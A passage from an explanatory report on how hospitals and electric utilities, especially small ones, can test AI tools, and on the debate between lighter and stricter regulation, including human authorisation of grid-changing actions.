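Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI, after adjusting for other differences. Among hospitals that used it, those in a system were 43 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves. These figures measure adoption, not testing, but a hospital that can build or adapt a model probably also has staff who can evaluate one.

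Hospitals that used AI reported an average of about nine uses each. If each use took the 200 hours that the Würzburg radiotherapy team needed to prepare and update one hazard analysis, a hospital would spend about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Simpler tools would take less time, but this total excludes silent trials and repeat work after updates.

Some small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model properly. A rural hospital with 600 admissions a year would need almost nine years to reach the 5,300 in the earlier sepsis example, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then. Several small hospitals could pool their results if they used the same model version and threshold and reported each site's figures separately.

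Small utilities have a similar problem. A rural electricity cooperative may have only a few control-room staff and no data scientist, and a dangerous grid condition may occur there only once in decades. The cooperative can join a shared project such as SAFERai.power, but that takes money and expert time. If it buys AI as part of a larger software package, it may also be unable to inspect the model or refuse an update.

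Hospitals and utilities could use contracts to move some of this burden to suppliers, by requiring notice of updates, access to earlier versions and help with local tests. Large customers can more easily demand these terms. According to Mondaq, it is unclear who would be liable if AI contributed to a failure at a power plant, and standard insurance policies may exclude losses from AI. A small company could therefore have to pay for a fault it had no practical way to find.

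### Lighter and stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that review before sale can delay useful products without making them safer. Software that reminds a doctor about a drug allergy needs less scrutiny than software that diagnoses cancer, and the FDA has limited staff to review both. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as part of an effort to get AI products to market faster and into wider use. If such a product works, patients benefit sooner, and small developers can compete with companies that can afford a long application.

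EEPower argues that detailed rules can also become outdated, because AI changes in months while rulemaking takes years, and that a rule written for one state's grid may not suit another with rural cooperatives or a different electricity market. It instead recommends broad principles, with one firm requirement: a person must authorise any action that changes the state of the grid, either directly or through a procedure approved in advance, and a tamper-proof log must record each step.

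That requirement would make failures much easier to investigate. It would do less to prevent them if operators routinely approve the AI's advice, or if an approved procedure lets the software act in milliseconds. A utility would still need to test the software and the people supervising it.

The case for stricter rules is that voluntary testing has already missed serious problems. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was in wide use when outside researchers found its weaknesses. The recall studies described earlier also link a lack of clinical validation to more recalls, though not conclusively. Buyers cannot easily favor safer products if suppliers do not publish comparable results.

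Stricter rules might not help small organisations. If every hospital had to run its own full trial, large hospital groups would comply, but small hospitals might have to give up useful tools. A regulator could instead require the supplier to test each high-risk product at several kinds of site, including small ones, and publish the results for each. Each hospital would then only need to check what differs at its own site, such as scanners, data connections and staffing.

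Much of the disagreement is about which products should get this treatment. Light rules are easiest to defend when a person has time to notice an error and can reverse its effects, as with a draft maintenance schedule. They are harder to defend for urgent alerts or automatic grid control, where a user has little chance to correct a mistake. The FDA already regulates decision-support software more strictly when the decision is urgent, but US state commissions have no equivalent rule for AI on local power networks.
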